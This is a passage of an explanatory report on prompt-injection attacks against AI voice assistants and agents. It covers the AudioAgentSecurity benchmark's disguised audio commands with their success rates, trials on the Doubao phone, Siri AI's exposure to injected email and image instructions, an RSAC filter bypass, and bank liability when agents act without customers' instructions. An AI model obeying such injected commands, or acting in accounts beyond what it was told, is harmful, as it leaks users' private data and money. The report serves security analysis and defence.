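These commands may work because models rely more on the words than on the voice. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Still Between Us?* that speech models often mistake another person's interruption for the rest of the user's sentence. If a user asks about ordering the new pasta and a companion says they'd rather have the usual, the model may respond as if the user had changed their mind.

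### Three kinds of disguise

Two of the ten methods, including the ultrasonic one from DolphinAttack, move the command to frequencies that people can't hear. The researchers intended both for quiet places such as offices and libraries.

Five methods distort the command until it sounds like interference or background noise. People nearby can hear the sound but can't make out words, so these methods suit a busy street or a car.

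The other three keep the command as ordinary speech but change its speed or put it into a dialect or a foreign language, so the user is unlikely to understand it. In a café, one more voice attracts little attention. The model may understand a language that the user doesn't, as in Yair's attack on Gemini.

### The AudioAgentSecurity benchmark

To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of instructions, each with a harmless request and a malicious command. The pairs cover eight kinds of task, including smart-home control, finance, navigation and private messages. Synthetic voices read them out, and a computer mixed the two recordings in each pair. The researchers tested 11 models on the resulting 2,160 attack samples.

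Each model could call more than 50 simulated tools. Another language model, Qwen-Max, judged from the replies and tool calls whether the tested model had followed the attacker's instructions. The attacks succeeded in 49% of trials on average, and in 69.10% of trials on Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Attack success | User's request completed, no attack | User's request completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
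| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.1% | 93.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 56.4% | 79.5% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 55.6% | 82.0% | 26.3% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 53.1% | 87.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5% | 65.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 49.6% | 83.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.1% | 93.5% | 34.6% |
| MiMo-Audio | 44.3% | 66.5% | 12.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 32.9% | 61.5% | 16.9% |
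| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.0% | 42.0% | 10.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite looks like the safest model, but it probably resisted many commands because it couldn't follow them. It completed only 42% of ordinary requests even without an attack. The researchers call this a capability paradox: a model that understands speech better also understands the attacker better. Their figures mostly support this, with a correlation of about 0.8 between completing ordinary requests and following malicious ones. Qwen3-Omni-Flash is an encouraging exception, since it completed the most ordinary requests but followed the attacker less often than average.

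The choice of disguise mattered even more than the choice of model. The last column below shows the results after the researchers added their own defence, which separates the voices.

| Disguise | Method | Average success | Success on Gemini 3 Pro | Average success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | Ultrasound (DolphinAttack) | 81.6% | 92.0% | 34.0% |
| Inaudible | Other high frequency | 70.6% | 86.5% | 2.3% |
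| Distorted | Pulses | 75.5% | 91.0% | 25.1% |
| Distorted | Noise texture | 49.0% | 74.0% | 6.2% |
| Distorted | Scrambled spectrum | 33.0% | 66.0% | 2.3% |
| Distorted | Inverted spectrum | 7.6% | 26.0% | 0.7% |
| Distorted | Whisper | 5.8% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Not understood | Foreign language | 72.4% | 90.5% | 29.0% |
| Not understood | Dialect | 56.2% | 70.5% | 18.8% |
| Not understood | Changed speed | 42.3% | 78.5% | 20.4% |

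The high score for ultrasound calls for some caution, because a file mixed on a computer doesn't show how often a real microphone would turn the signal back into speech.

Whispered commands rarely worked, but the models completed only 23% of users' requests while one was playing. In at least 71% of those trials, the model carried out neither the user's request nor the attacker's command. A real user would probably repeat the request, which would give the attacker another try.

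No money moved and no private data leaked in any of these tests. Liu and colleagues warn that a tool call in their sandbox doesn't prove that a deployed assistant would carry out the same action. In one trial a model removed the limit on bank transfers, but a real bank might have asked for a PIN first. The researchers also acknowledge that Qwen-Max could misjudge a reply. With about 200 trials for each combination of model and method, those rates have a margin of error of up to seven percentage points.

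### Playing the commands through the air

The researchers then tested the attacks in a real room. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the microphone to 28% when they turned it 90 degrees away. The best combinations of model and method still worked about half the time at 90 degrees, so an attacker doesn't always need to aim carefully.

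Success also fell with distance, especially for the inaudible commands. Foreign-language commands were less affected. The researchers tested them on three more models at two, three, four and five metres, and the commands worked in 10 of the 12 cases. The paper records each case only as a success or a failure, so these results don't give a reliable success rate.

Precise timing didn't seem to matter. In the computer-mixed samples, the attack's success rate stayed level or rose as the command covered more of the user's speech. But when the command covered more than three-quarters of the user's own request, the models often completed that request less than 20% of the time.

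Other researchers have attacked speech systems through the air. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes an attack that manipulated the output of open speech recognisers in 90–97% of trials in an office. It also reports a test on live speech from five volunteers. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) extends near-ultrasonic attacks to commercial language models, although its aim is jailbreaking.

### Trials on the Doubao phone

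Liu and colleagues also attacked a commercial product, the Doubao AI phone, whose assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance can operate other apps. They recruited 20 volunteers aged 20 to 40 from their own laboratory, all of whom had passed a hearing test. Each volunteer asked the phone to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers played commands at it. The volunteers did not know when the attacks would happen or which type would be used. Each did ten trials with each kind of disguise, for a total of 600 trials, some indoors and some outdoors.

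Inaudible commands worked in about 60% of trials, and the volunteers seldom noticed them. Distorted commands also worked often, but the volunteers tended to hear them. When commands used altered speed, dialects or foreign languages, the volunteers might notice a voice but not understand it. These trials are stronger evidence that the attack works than the benchmark alone, because the phone's own microphone had to pick up the command while a person was speaking. But 20 people from one laboratory are too few to show how often the public would notice.

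In a separate demonstration, the researchers used an inaudible command to make the phone share its live location through a map app and text the link to the attacker. This is stronger evidence than a simulated tool call because a commercial phone carried out the whole sequence. But it is only one case, and the paper describes the office as noisy in one passage and quiet in another. The researchers informed the Doubao and Qwen teams before publishing, but they don't report a fix.

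Ma reports in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (2026) that ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant in September 2026, following a technology preview in December 2025. The study came out in July, so its trials must have involved the earlier version. According to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026), the new version can search the phone's photos, messages and notes, which gives an attacker more to look for.

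The new version also has a button that checks the owner's fingerprint before starting the assistant, according to IT之家's *豆包手机助手通过泰尔实验室首批端云协同机密计算能力评测* (2026). This would stop a stranger from starting a conversation with that button, but it wouldn't stop someone from talking over the owner once the conversation had begun.

App makers have done more to limit the possible damage. In October 2026, Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* reported that 151 apps, including the payment service Alipay, had refused to let the Doubao assistant operate them. A hijacked assistant should therefore be unable to make a payment by operating Alipay.

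### Can newer models tell who is speaking?

Google and OpenAI have released newer voice models since this benchmark. Several later studies tested whether such models could ignore speech meant for someone else and keep track of who had asked for what when more than one person was speaking. None of these studies included an attacker.

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models by playing background speech, or remarks addressed to someone else, during the user's turn. GPT-Realtime-2.1 correctly stayed silent in 93.5% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in 79.0%. But even after staying silent, GPT-Realtime-2.1 let the irrelevant speech into its later replies in 26% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did so in 19%. An attacker could exploit this, because a planted command doesn't need an immediate answer.

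Quiet speech is harder for models to use. In *MSI-Bench*, Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) hid facts in a background voice and asked models about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 62.5% of the facts when the background voice was eight decibels louder than the main one, but only 15.6% when it was eight decibels quieter. People did no better at the quieter level. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues had to boost their commands.

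Xiong and colleagues also tested cases in which one speaker asked for something that only another speaker could authorise. GPT Realtime 2.1 handled 86.5% of these cases correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.0%. Gemini still made mistakes even with a transcript that labelled every speaker, so better transcription and speaker identification alone wouldn't solve the problem.

The most recent study, *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested four commercial voice agents in simulated group conversations. Depending on the agent, 22–72% of the sessions that involved tools included at least one tool call that was unauthorised or attributed to the wrong person. ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0 had the highest rate. In one restaurant scene, Cameron, a guest who had no access to the booking, asked about the size of the party. Gemini 3.8 Live mistook Cameron for another guest, Avery, and looked up the booking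 twice under Avery's name. The software that ran the tools accepted the agent's identification of the speaker without checking it.

Nobody in these scenes disguised their voice or tried to deceive the agent, so the error rates don't measure how often attacks would succeed. They do make it unlikely that newer models are free of the weakness. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant can recognize speech correctly without identifying where it came from or whether the speaker has any authority.

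### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues propose a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification, or CADV, which checks the sound before the assistant acts on it. It first splits the recording into two tracks, one with the main voice and one with whatever else might be a voice. If the second track is loud enough to matter, CADV turns each voice into a list of numbers that describes how it sounds and measures how similar the lists are. It adjusts for quiet voices, which are harder to compare. Finally, it transcribes the second track to check whether it contains meaningful words rather than, say, laughter. CADV blocks the request only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different voice and contains a possible instruction.

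The owner doesn't have to enrol their voice, because CADV compares only the voices in the recording. It detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the method, and reduced the average success rate of the ten attack methods from 49% to 14%. It worked better than written warnings to the model, which take effect only after the model has received the mixed sound. About a third of the ultrasonic commands still succeeded.

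CADV has more trouble with innocent conversations. The researchers mixed harmless requests with recordings of everyday places, using 200 requests for each:

| Background | Requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Station | 0% |
| Street traffic | 0.5% |
| Bus | 1% |
| Park | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 14% |
| Office meeting | 35% |

CADV can detect that two people are speaking but can't distinguish a colleague's remark from an attack. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm suspicious requests. At the rate seen in the meeting, this would interrupt more than a third of harmless requests, and an attacker might also be able to give the confirmation.

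An attacker could also play back the user's voice or a good imitation of it, which the researchers acknowledge would make CADV less reliable. A command played while the user is silent might also get through, since the recording would contain only one voice.

### At home, in a car or in a café

Liu and colleagues call their results "realistic lower bounds", meaning that a real attacker could expect to do at least as well. That seems too strong, because most of their figures come from audio files mixed on a computer, and the ultrasonic trials on the phone used a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker. They also say the attack needs testing on more phones and on smart speakers.

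At home, the most likely attacker is someone the owner has let in, such as a guest or a partner. They can get close and may know when the owner uses the assistant and what it can control. But a strange noise or an unfamiliar voice would stand out in a quiet room, so they would probably need ultrasound. They might find it easier to pick up the owner's phone, or to speak to the assistant when the owner is out.

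In a car, engine noise helps hide a distorted command, but few strangers get within range of the microphone. The attacker would have to be a passenger or get the command into something the car's speakers were playing.

A café gives strangers the best opportunity. They can sit a few metres away and play a foreign-language command from an ordinary speaker, and CADV raises many false alarms in such places. They still have to catch someone talking to an assistant, guess which apps it can use, and hope that nobody nearby understands the language. The victim is also likely to be holding the phone and might see it open the wrong app. A command to text the victim's location to the attacker may also leave the attacker's number on the victim's phone.

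## Siri and access to photos, messages and the screen

In June 2026, Apple (2026) presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant that can search the user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and act in other apps. At the launch, a presenter asked it to plan a party for a World Cup match. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes how Siri took the schedule from the internet, searched the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies, drafted an invitation with the recipe and prepared to send it to a group chat.

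In that one request, Siri read material from the web, searched private messages and prepared to send something out. Willison considers all three necessary for data theft, and Sullivan points out that the new Siri combines them.

### What Siri AI can read and do

Apple's examples of what Siri AI can find include a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, a hotel confirmation number in an old email and photos from a recent trip. Siri AI can also search notes and files, as well as other companies' apps if their developers add the contents to Spotlight, the device's search index. dev.ua's *The new Siri can now find information based on your messages* reports that the index took just over a week to build on a WIRED reporter's phone, and that owners can exclude individual apps.

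Siri AI can draft emails, edit and share sets of photos, and copy events from a web page into the calendar. In the US, it can split a bill with friends through Apple Cash from the camera app. In *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*, Tsai (2026) quotes Apple as saying Siri AI can already send WhatsApp messages and will soon draft emails in Outlook. He also quotes the reviewer Federico Viticci, who wished it had an "agent mode" and found the actions fairly simple. These limits may rule out some elaborate attacks, but finding one private item and sending it to someone takes only two actions.

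Apple (2026) began releasing Siri AI on 14 September, as a beta in English for recent iPhones, iPads, Macs, Apple Watches and the Vision Pro headset. It announced more languages on 26 October. At launch, Siri AI was not available in China, or on iPhones and iPads in the EU.

Google's Gemini has similar access. It can read Gmail and, if the owner connects the service, search Google Photos. Before the launch, MacRumors (2026) expected Siri to give iPhone owners some of the features that Android users already had through Gemini. Gmail and Google Photos keep their contents on Google's servers, while Siri searches an index on the phone. Alexa+ depends more on what customers give it, such as documents and images they send and accounts they link, and it often runs on a speaker that the whole household uses.

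### Confirmations and locked phones

Apple explained its safeguards to app developers in the talk *Secure your app* (2026). Apps offer actions to Siri, and Siri's model chooses which to call, just as other assistants' models choose tools. Apple acknowledges that an attacker could influence the choice. In one of its examples, a user asks for a summary of an email, and text in the email makes the model open a web address with the email's contents added to the end. The calendar attacks on Gemini sent out meeting titles in the same way. In another example, a user wants to message their mother, but an injected instruction changes the recipient to the attacker.

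Before an action runs, separate software estimates its risk by combining a fixed rating of the action's possible side effects with the current state of the system. Deleting data, sending it out and changing shared content all raise the rating. If the overall risk is high, Siri asks the user for confirmation and doesn't run the action if the user declines. This is more reliable than having the model determine when confirmation is needed, as Voxtral-Mini did in the AudioHijack tests.

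Even a timer can carry a prompt injection, because it can have a label and the model writes the label. An attacker could get an instruction stored there, and Siri would load it into its context when the owner later asked which timers were running. Apple therefore doesn't fully exempt timers from confirmation.

Apple keeps the ratings internal, so outsiders can't tell exactly which requests make Siri ask for confirmation. Searching for a photo probably doesn't, since owners do it often. The confirmation would have to come when Siri tried to send the photo. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes an Automatically Send Messages setting that lets Siri send messages without confirmation, though the options vary with the version of Siri. It is unclear whether the risk check can still make Siri ask when this setting is on.

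Siri also answers some requests while the phone is locked. Apple warns that someone holding a locked phone could use this to access data or trigger actions, and Siri can require the owner to unlock the phone first. For standard types of action, such as deleting photos, Apple sets a minimum requirement that developers can make stricter but not weaker. Developers set the rule themselves for actions they design, so a careless developer could expose an app's data to anyone who picks up the phone.

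### What a photo library adds

People use their phone's camera as a notebook, so a typical photo library may contain thousands of pictures of family and holidays along with photos of a passport, a driving licence, both sides of a bank card and a Wi-Fi password. The owner may have forgotten that some of these photos exist.

A photo library is much more useful to a thief who can search it. Copying 20,000 photos of two megabytes each, for example, means moving 40 gigabytes, which takes a long time and might attract attention, and someone then has to look through the photos. But if the assistant can find a picture of a passport and read it, the attacker needs only the number, which fits in a text message or at the end of a web address. PhoneArena's *New and smarter Siri AI now lives inside Dynamic Island* gives searching the phone for a passport number as an example of what Siri AI can do for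 the phone's owner.

Ordinary family photos can also be dangerous if an attacker gets them. Photos usually record when and where they were taken, and owners can attach names to faces. A request for recent pictures of a particular child might reveal their school, their football club and the days they go there. An abusive former partner could learn the victim's new address from a photo taken in the kitchen. Such a leak is harder to remedy than a stolen passport or bank card, because a family can't easily change a child's face or school.

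Photos of identity papers could also help a criminal impersonate the owner to a bank. No published attack has used Siri AI to extract any of these pictures, so the danger is inferred from what the assistant can search and send.

### Instructions in pictures and on the screen

Pictures can also carry an attacker's instructions into the model. Apple's on-device models accept images as well as text, and Cult of Mac reports that they can extract text and QR codes from images. If a stranger sends a picture containing a written command and the owner asks Siri about it, the command may enter the model's context along with the owner's question. NowSecure (2026), which tests mobile app security, warns that the on-device model remains vulnerable to prompt injection from untrusted content on the phone.

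The screen creates a similar opening for prompt injection. The owner decides when to ask Siri about a web page or group chat, but other people may control some of the advertisements, comments or messages on display.

Researchers have tested both routes on other systems. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got LLaVA to follow instructions by altering pictures, but simply writing the instruction in the picture didn't work. Greshake and colleagues steered Bing Chat with hidden text on a web page. Neither group tested Siri, and models have changed a great deal since 2023. Still, the results show that a model can treat an image or an open page as a command. As models get better at reading text in images, written instructions in pictures may become more likely to work.

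### Three ways to lose a passport photo

A photo of a passport in an iPhone's library is exposed to three different risks that discussions of privacy often merge. The company behind the assistant could hold the photo, someone else in the household could ask the assistant for it, or an injected command could extract it.

#### Apple

Siri AI can look for the photo without sending the library to Apple, because the search index and the software that carries out app actions run entirely on the device. If the request needs a larger model, the phone may send it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to process requests without keeping them. In *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, dated 14 September 2026, Apple says it cannot access the data there. Apple may record how large a request was and how long it took, but not its contents. Owners can export a log of the requests their device has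 sent.

Outside experts can inspect Private Cloud Compute. However, Sullivan reports that Apple refined its top cloud model from Google's Gemini, and that some of the processing might happen in Google's data centres. Until researchers can inspect that arrangement too, he writes, people largely have to trust Apple's assurance that it is secure.

The earlier Siri sent more data to Apple. Magid (2025) found in *AppleStorm* that it sent audio, messaging data and information about active apps to Apple's servers, and that Siri still worked when one of those servers was blocked. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, written in February 2026, before the rebuilt Siri, allows the company to keep transcripts of requests for up to two years under a random identifier. It also lists the names of people in Photos among the labels that a device may send. Processing more on the device reduces the risk that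 Apple will lose or hand over a user's data, such as photos, because Apple receives less of it.

#### Someone else at home

If a phone is unlocked, a flatmate can ask Siri for the owner's passport photo without defeating any encryption. Asking is quicker than scrolling through the library and works even if the flatmate doesn't know where to look. If the phone is locked, the protection depends on whether that request requires unlocking. Where the picture is processed doesn't affect this risk.

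A phone usually has one owner, but parents, children and guests may all share a kitchen speaker, which makes it harder to decide who may ask it for personal information. Owners of Apple's HomePod speaker can choose whether to allow Personal Requests, which use information from their phone. Neither of Apple's launch announcements lists the HomePod among the products that run Siri AI.

The risk extends beyond speakers because Apple's new Siri app copies a person's conversations to their other devices through iCloud. If a parent uses their phone to ask about a medical appointment, children using an iPad signed in to the same account may see the answer. In November 2026, Apple began selling HomeView, a device for entertainment and managing the home that several people are likely to use.

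#### An injected command

Suppose a stranger sends the owner an email with a hidden instruction to find a passport photo and text it to an outside number. When the owner asks Siri to summarise the email, the instruction enters the model's context. If the model follows it, Siri searches the phone's index, finds the photo and passes it to the messaging app.

Every step before sending can happen on the device, and Apple may never see the photo, but the photo still leaves in an ordinary message from the owner's account. Running the model on the device doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is using the model's permission to send data. Sullivan makes the same point about encryption, which protects data in storage and in transit but can't stop an assistant from misusing access it already has.

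NowSecure rates the on-device model as a lower risk for data theft because no data leaves the phone. That is reasonable for an app that only summarises text, but much less so for an assistant that can send messages. Running a model on a phone may also make injection somewhat easier, because the model has to be small. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* reports that attacks presented at the RSAC security conference exploited Apple's use of weaker local models before larger ones in the cloud.

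Restricting what Siri can do helps more. If the owner excludes Photos from Siri's access, Siri shouldn't be able to find a photo of a passport when it follows an injected command. A confirmation that clearly showed the photo and the recipient would also give the owner a chance to stop the theft. But in his attacks on Gemini, Yair got users to approve actions without knowing it.

### A test on Apple Intelligence

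*Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from the organisation behind the RSAC conference, describes the best-documented injection test on Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. The test was on the on-device model that Apple makes available to app developers. A request to the model passes through a filter that looks for malicious input, then the model's own trained safeguards, then another filter that checks the answer. An attacker has to get past all three to control the result.

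The researchers combined two techniques. One, called Neural Execs, uses text that looks like gibberish to a person but makes a model follow the attacker's instruction. The other, AppleInsider reports, disguises text with features of Unicode, the standard for representing characters. In a test with 100 random prompts, the attack produced the result the researchers wanted 76% of the time. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

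RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and one million Apple customers were using vulnerable apps when it discovered the problem. It warned that an attacker could manipulate any data those apps made available to the model. The 76% figure measures how often the researchers controlled the model's output, not how often they stole data. They ran their tests before Siri AI existed, on the model that apps use, and didn't test whether Siri could be made to send a photo to a stranger. The result is good evidence that Apple's filters could fail, but it says little about how often an attack on Siri AI would succeed.

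The researchers told Apple about their findings on 15 October 2025. RSAC says the attack worked before Apple updated its operating systems, and heise online reports that Apple has fixed the flaws. In a later talk to developers, Apple calls the wider problem of indirect prompt injection an active area of research and recommends finding out how exposed an app is, then reducing the risk. The measures it suggests include marking untrusted text for the model, removing sensitive details and asking for confirmation. Apple says it used some of the suggested measures in designing Siri AI, but doesn't specify which.

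In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argued that EU competition rules would force it to give rival assistants direct access to private data and control over other apps. It said researchers had already shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple had proposed giving other assistants the same capabilities more safely through an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, but the European Commission rejected the plan. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, said Apple had been "simply unable" to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards.

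Apple has a commercial reason to keep rivals out, and it doesn't name the research its statement relies on. The concern is still sound, and it applies to Siri AI too, because Siri also reads messages from strangers and can send its owner's photos.

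## AI assistants and bank accounts

A criminal might use a stolen passport photo to get into its owner's bank account, but an assistant that can already use the account offers a more direct way in. In autumn 2026, several large US banks restricted AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for their users) and told customers they could be liable for what an agent did with their money. These measures apply to AI agents in general, but they matter for voice assistants because people can speak to ChatGPT or Gemini as well as type, and an attacker who injects a command can use whatever account access the assistant has.

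### From a joint warning to new terms

On 22 September, six banks published a report on AI agents that shop for people. The banks were Bank of America and Capital One from the US, NatWest, ING, New Zealand's ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They warned that agents might ask for customers' card details and type them straight into websites, or steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks wanted agents to disclose their part in a transaction, and customers to be free to choose their AI shopping services.

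By mid-October, US banks had moved from warnings to restrictions. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the policies of three banks. Citi does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make payments on its digital platforms. JPMorgan will keep them out until it has built its own protective tools, and said there could be thousands of "rogue agents". Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises, and wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

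A week later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major banks were detecting agents they had not authorised inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password, but some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without the customer's instructions. Mills relies mainly on unnamed sources. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, although it had reportedly begun blocking outside agents.

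An agent that seems to act alone may have misunderstood a request, made a mistake or followed an attacker's planted instruction. These cases look much the same to the bank, which sees a correct login followed by an unexpected action. Mills' sources said many banks can't tell whether an agent acted on a customer's instructions.

Bank of America then emailed customers asking them not to share their usernames and passwords with AI tools. If they did, it wrote, "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access." The warning doesn't override federal protection for transfers that really are unauthorised, as Keverenge (2026) points out in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*.

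In November, other banks put similar warnings into their terms. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reported that Citi told customers they were responsible for agents acting on their behalf. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi's new terms treat everything an agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, and that PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms. Citi would presumably treat an injected command in the same way as a hack. Wells Fargo's version, which took effect on 24 November, also holds customers responsible for their agents, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

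### What one injected command could do

Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's bank balance and recent transactions to an outside address, then transfer $2,000 to a new payee. The user asks the assistant to summarise the email, and the model follows the instruction. The outcome depends on how the assistant is connected to the bank.

#### A read-only link

Many apps reach bank accounts through a data intermediary such as Plaid. The customer typically logs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a digital token that lets the intermediary fetch information without knowing the password. Mills reports that most banks allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it, and that budgeting apps such as Quicken already have this access. Citi still permits such access through certain providers.

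With this kind of link, the $2,000 transfer fails because the assistant has no function for moving money. The bank enforces this limit, so it holds however thoroughly the attacker has manipulated the model.

The other half of the command can still work. The owner has allowed the assistant to read the transactions, so the bank has no reason to object, and the assistant might then email them out. The AudioHijack recordings got models to email calendar events in the same way. To stop this, the developer would have to restrict where the assistant can send financial data, or make it ask the owner first.

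Read-only access to a bank account makes direct theft much harder but does little to protect privacy. A few months of transactions can reveal a person's salary, rent, doctor and habits. They could also help a fraudster pose as the bank, since someone who can list a customer's last three payments sounds convincing. Some account links also share account and routing numbers, which a criminal in the US could use to attempt a direct debit.

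#### The customer's password

An agent with the customer's username and password can use the bank's website as the customer would. It might read years of statements, change the contact details, add a payee and send the $2,000. Unless the bank can tell the agent from the customer, the only obstacle is any extra check the bank applies to risky steps.

Banks often send a one-time code when a customer adds a payee. If the assistant can read the text message or email containing the code, an attacker could use the same injected command to fetch it. Gemini, for instance, can read out message notifications on Android. Requiring a fingerprint to approve the payee in the bank's own app is much safer because the assistant can't provide one, though the owner still has to notice what they are approving.

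Sharing a password also creates a risk outside the assistant. Сизов (2026), in *Bank of America*, warns that a security flaw in an assistant could leak the login details and let criminals into the account directly. The bank might also mistake the agent for a thief and lock the customer out. A read-only token is safer in this respect because it can't move money and the owner can cancel it without changing the password.

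#### Permission to pay

An assistant may also have permission to spend money through a stored card, a digital wallet or a payment service designed for agents. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for US retail banks, gives the example of asking an agent to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. The customer sets the conditions beforehand and does nothing at the time of payment.

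If the assistant's software enforces the $500 limit, the transfer of $2,000 fails. But an attacker could stay within the limit by planting an instruction on a shop's web page that makes the agent choose an overpriced laptop at $499, or pay $499 to a shop that never delivers. A list of approved sellers would help more, although it would rule out some of the bargains the customer wanted the agent to find.

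Human approval, which Bank of America prefers, would stop both the transfer and the bad purchase if the customer read the request carefully. The request has to show the real payee and amount on a screen that the model can't alter. Yair's attacks on Gemini show why a spoken "yes" to the assistant isn't enough.

| Access | What the injected command could obtain | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only link | Balances and transactions | The bank blocks payments, and the assistant limits where it sends data |
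| Password | Nearly anything the customer can do online | Approval in the bank's own app with a fingerprint or face scan |
| Permission to pay | Purchases or transfers within the limits | Spending limits, approved payees and a clear approval screen |

### Banking by voice

Banks once encouraged people to use voice assistants. Capital One launched an Alexa skill in 2016 that let customers ask for their balance, hear recent transactions and pay their credit card bill. Someone shouting commands through a window might have heard the balance or triggered an early card payment, but couldn't have used the bill payment feature to send themselves money.

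Google has since removed much of this system from its assistant. In June 2023 it closed Conversational Actions, which banks and other companies had used to build voice apps for Google Assistant. In January 2024 it announced that Assistant would stop sending payments by voice. Apple has let payment apps accept Siri requests since 2016, and Siri AI can now split a bill through Apple Cash in the US. Alexa still takes shopping orders. An attacker may therefore be able to spend the owner's money through Alexa or Siri even if the assistant isn't connected to a bank's website.

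General assistants are now taking over work that banks' own skills used to do. Meta's launch of its Muse personal assistant in September 2026 added to banks' worries about agents moving customers' money. Robinhood and Coinbase let agents manage investments. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* quotes an analyst, Crone, who sees ChatGPT Finances as a threat to banks that don't bring AI models into their own systems.

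Capital One set the limits on what its Alexa skill could do. When a customer gives a bank password to a general assistant, the AI company decides which actions the assistant may attempt, and the bank may not know the assistant is being used. A bank could set limits again by offering agents a supervised connection, for example one that allows payments only to people the customer has paid before.

### Who bears the loss in the US

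The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect people from unauthorised transfers out of their bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer does not benefit from it. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and a customer who waits more than 60 days after receiving a statement may bear all later losses that a prompt report would have prevented.

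The dispute centres on an exception in this definition. If a customer gives someone a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The Consumer Bankers Association argues that this may leave customers liable when an agent makes payments they didn't intend. Under Regulation E, a "person" can be an organisation, so a bank could argue that the customer gave access to the company that runs the agent.

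The exception fits some mistakes better than others. If a customer asks an agent to book a flight and it buys the wrong one, the agent was acting on the customer's request, so the bank's case is fairly strong. But if a stranger's email makes the agent send the stranger $2,000, the customer, who never gave the stranger access, could argue that the stranger initiated the transfer by misusing the customer's software, much as a criminal might use a virus on a home computer.

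The official commentary on Regulation E supports the customer's argument, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief obtained the means of access from the customer by fraud or robbery. But in an injection attack, the thief may never obtain the password, because the agent keeps it and makes the payment. The commentary wasn't written for that situation. The customer's argument still seems better, since the bank's reading would make the customer pay for a theft by someone they had never dealt with. A customer who promptly reported the $2,000 transfer would lose at most $50 under the customer's reading and the full $2,000 under the bank's.

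The banks' new terms can't take away a customer's rights under the Act, and the commentary doesn't let a bank increase a customer's liability for carelessness. If the injected transfer is unauthorised under federal law, Citi can't make it authorised by describing the agent's acts as the customer's own. The terms may still discourage customers from asking for their money back. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that in December California was examining whether banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the dispute to reach the courts.

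#### Proving what the customer asked for

In a lawsuit over an allegedly unauthorised transfer, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it. That is difficult when the bank can see what an AI agent spent but not what the customer told it to buy. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a payments conference discussed this problem. The AI company may have the conversation and the record of tool calls, but the bank usually doesn't.

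GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for companies, argues that existing law can allocate liability but that there is no reliable way to prove what authority someone gave an agent. GLEIF has an interest in this answer because digital identity is its business, but a record of that authority is still needed. If the customer had signed an instruction such as "spend up to $500 on a laptop", a bank could reject a transfer of $2,000 to an individual, but it still couldn't tell that a planted instruction had influenced the choice of a $499 laptop.

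#### The method of payment

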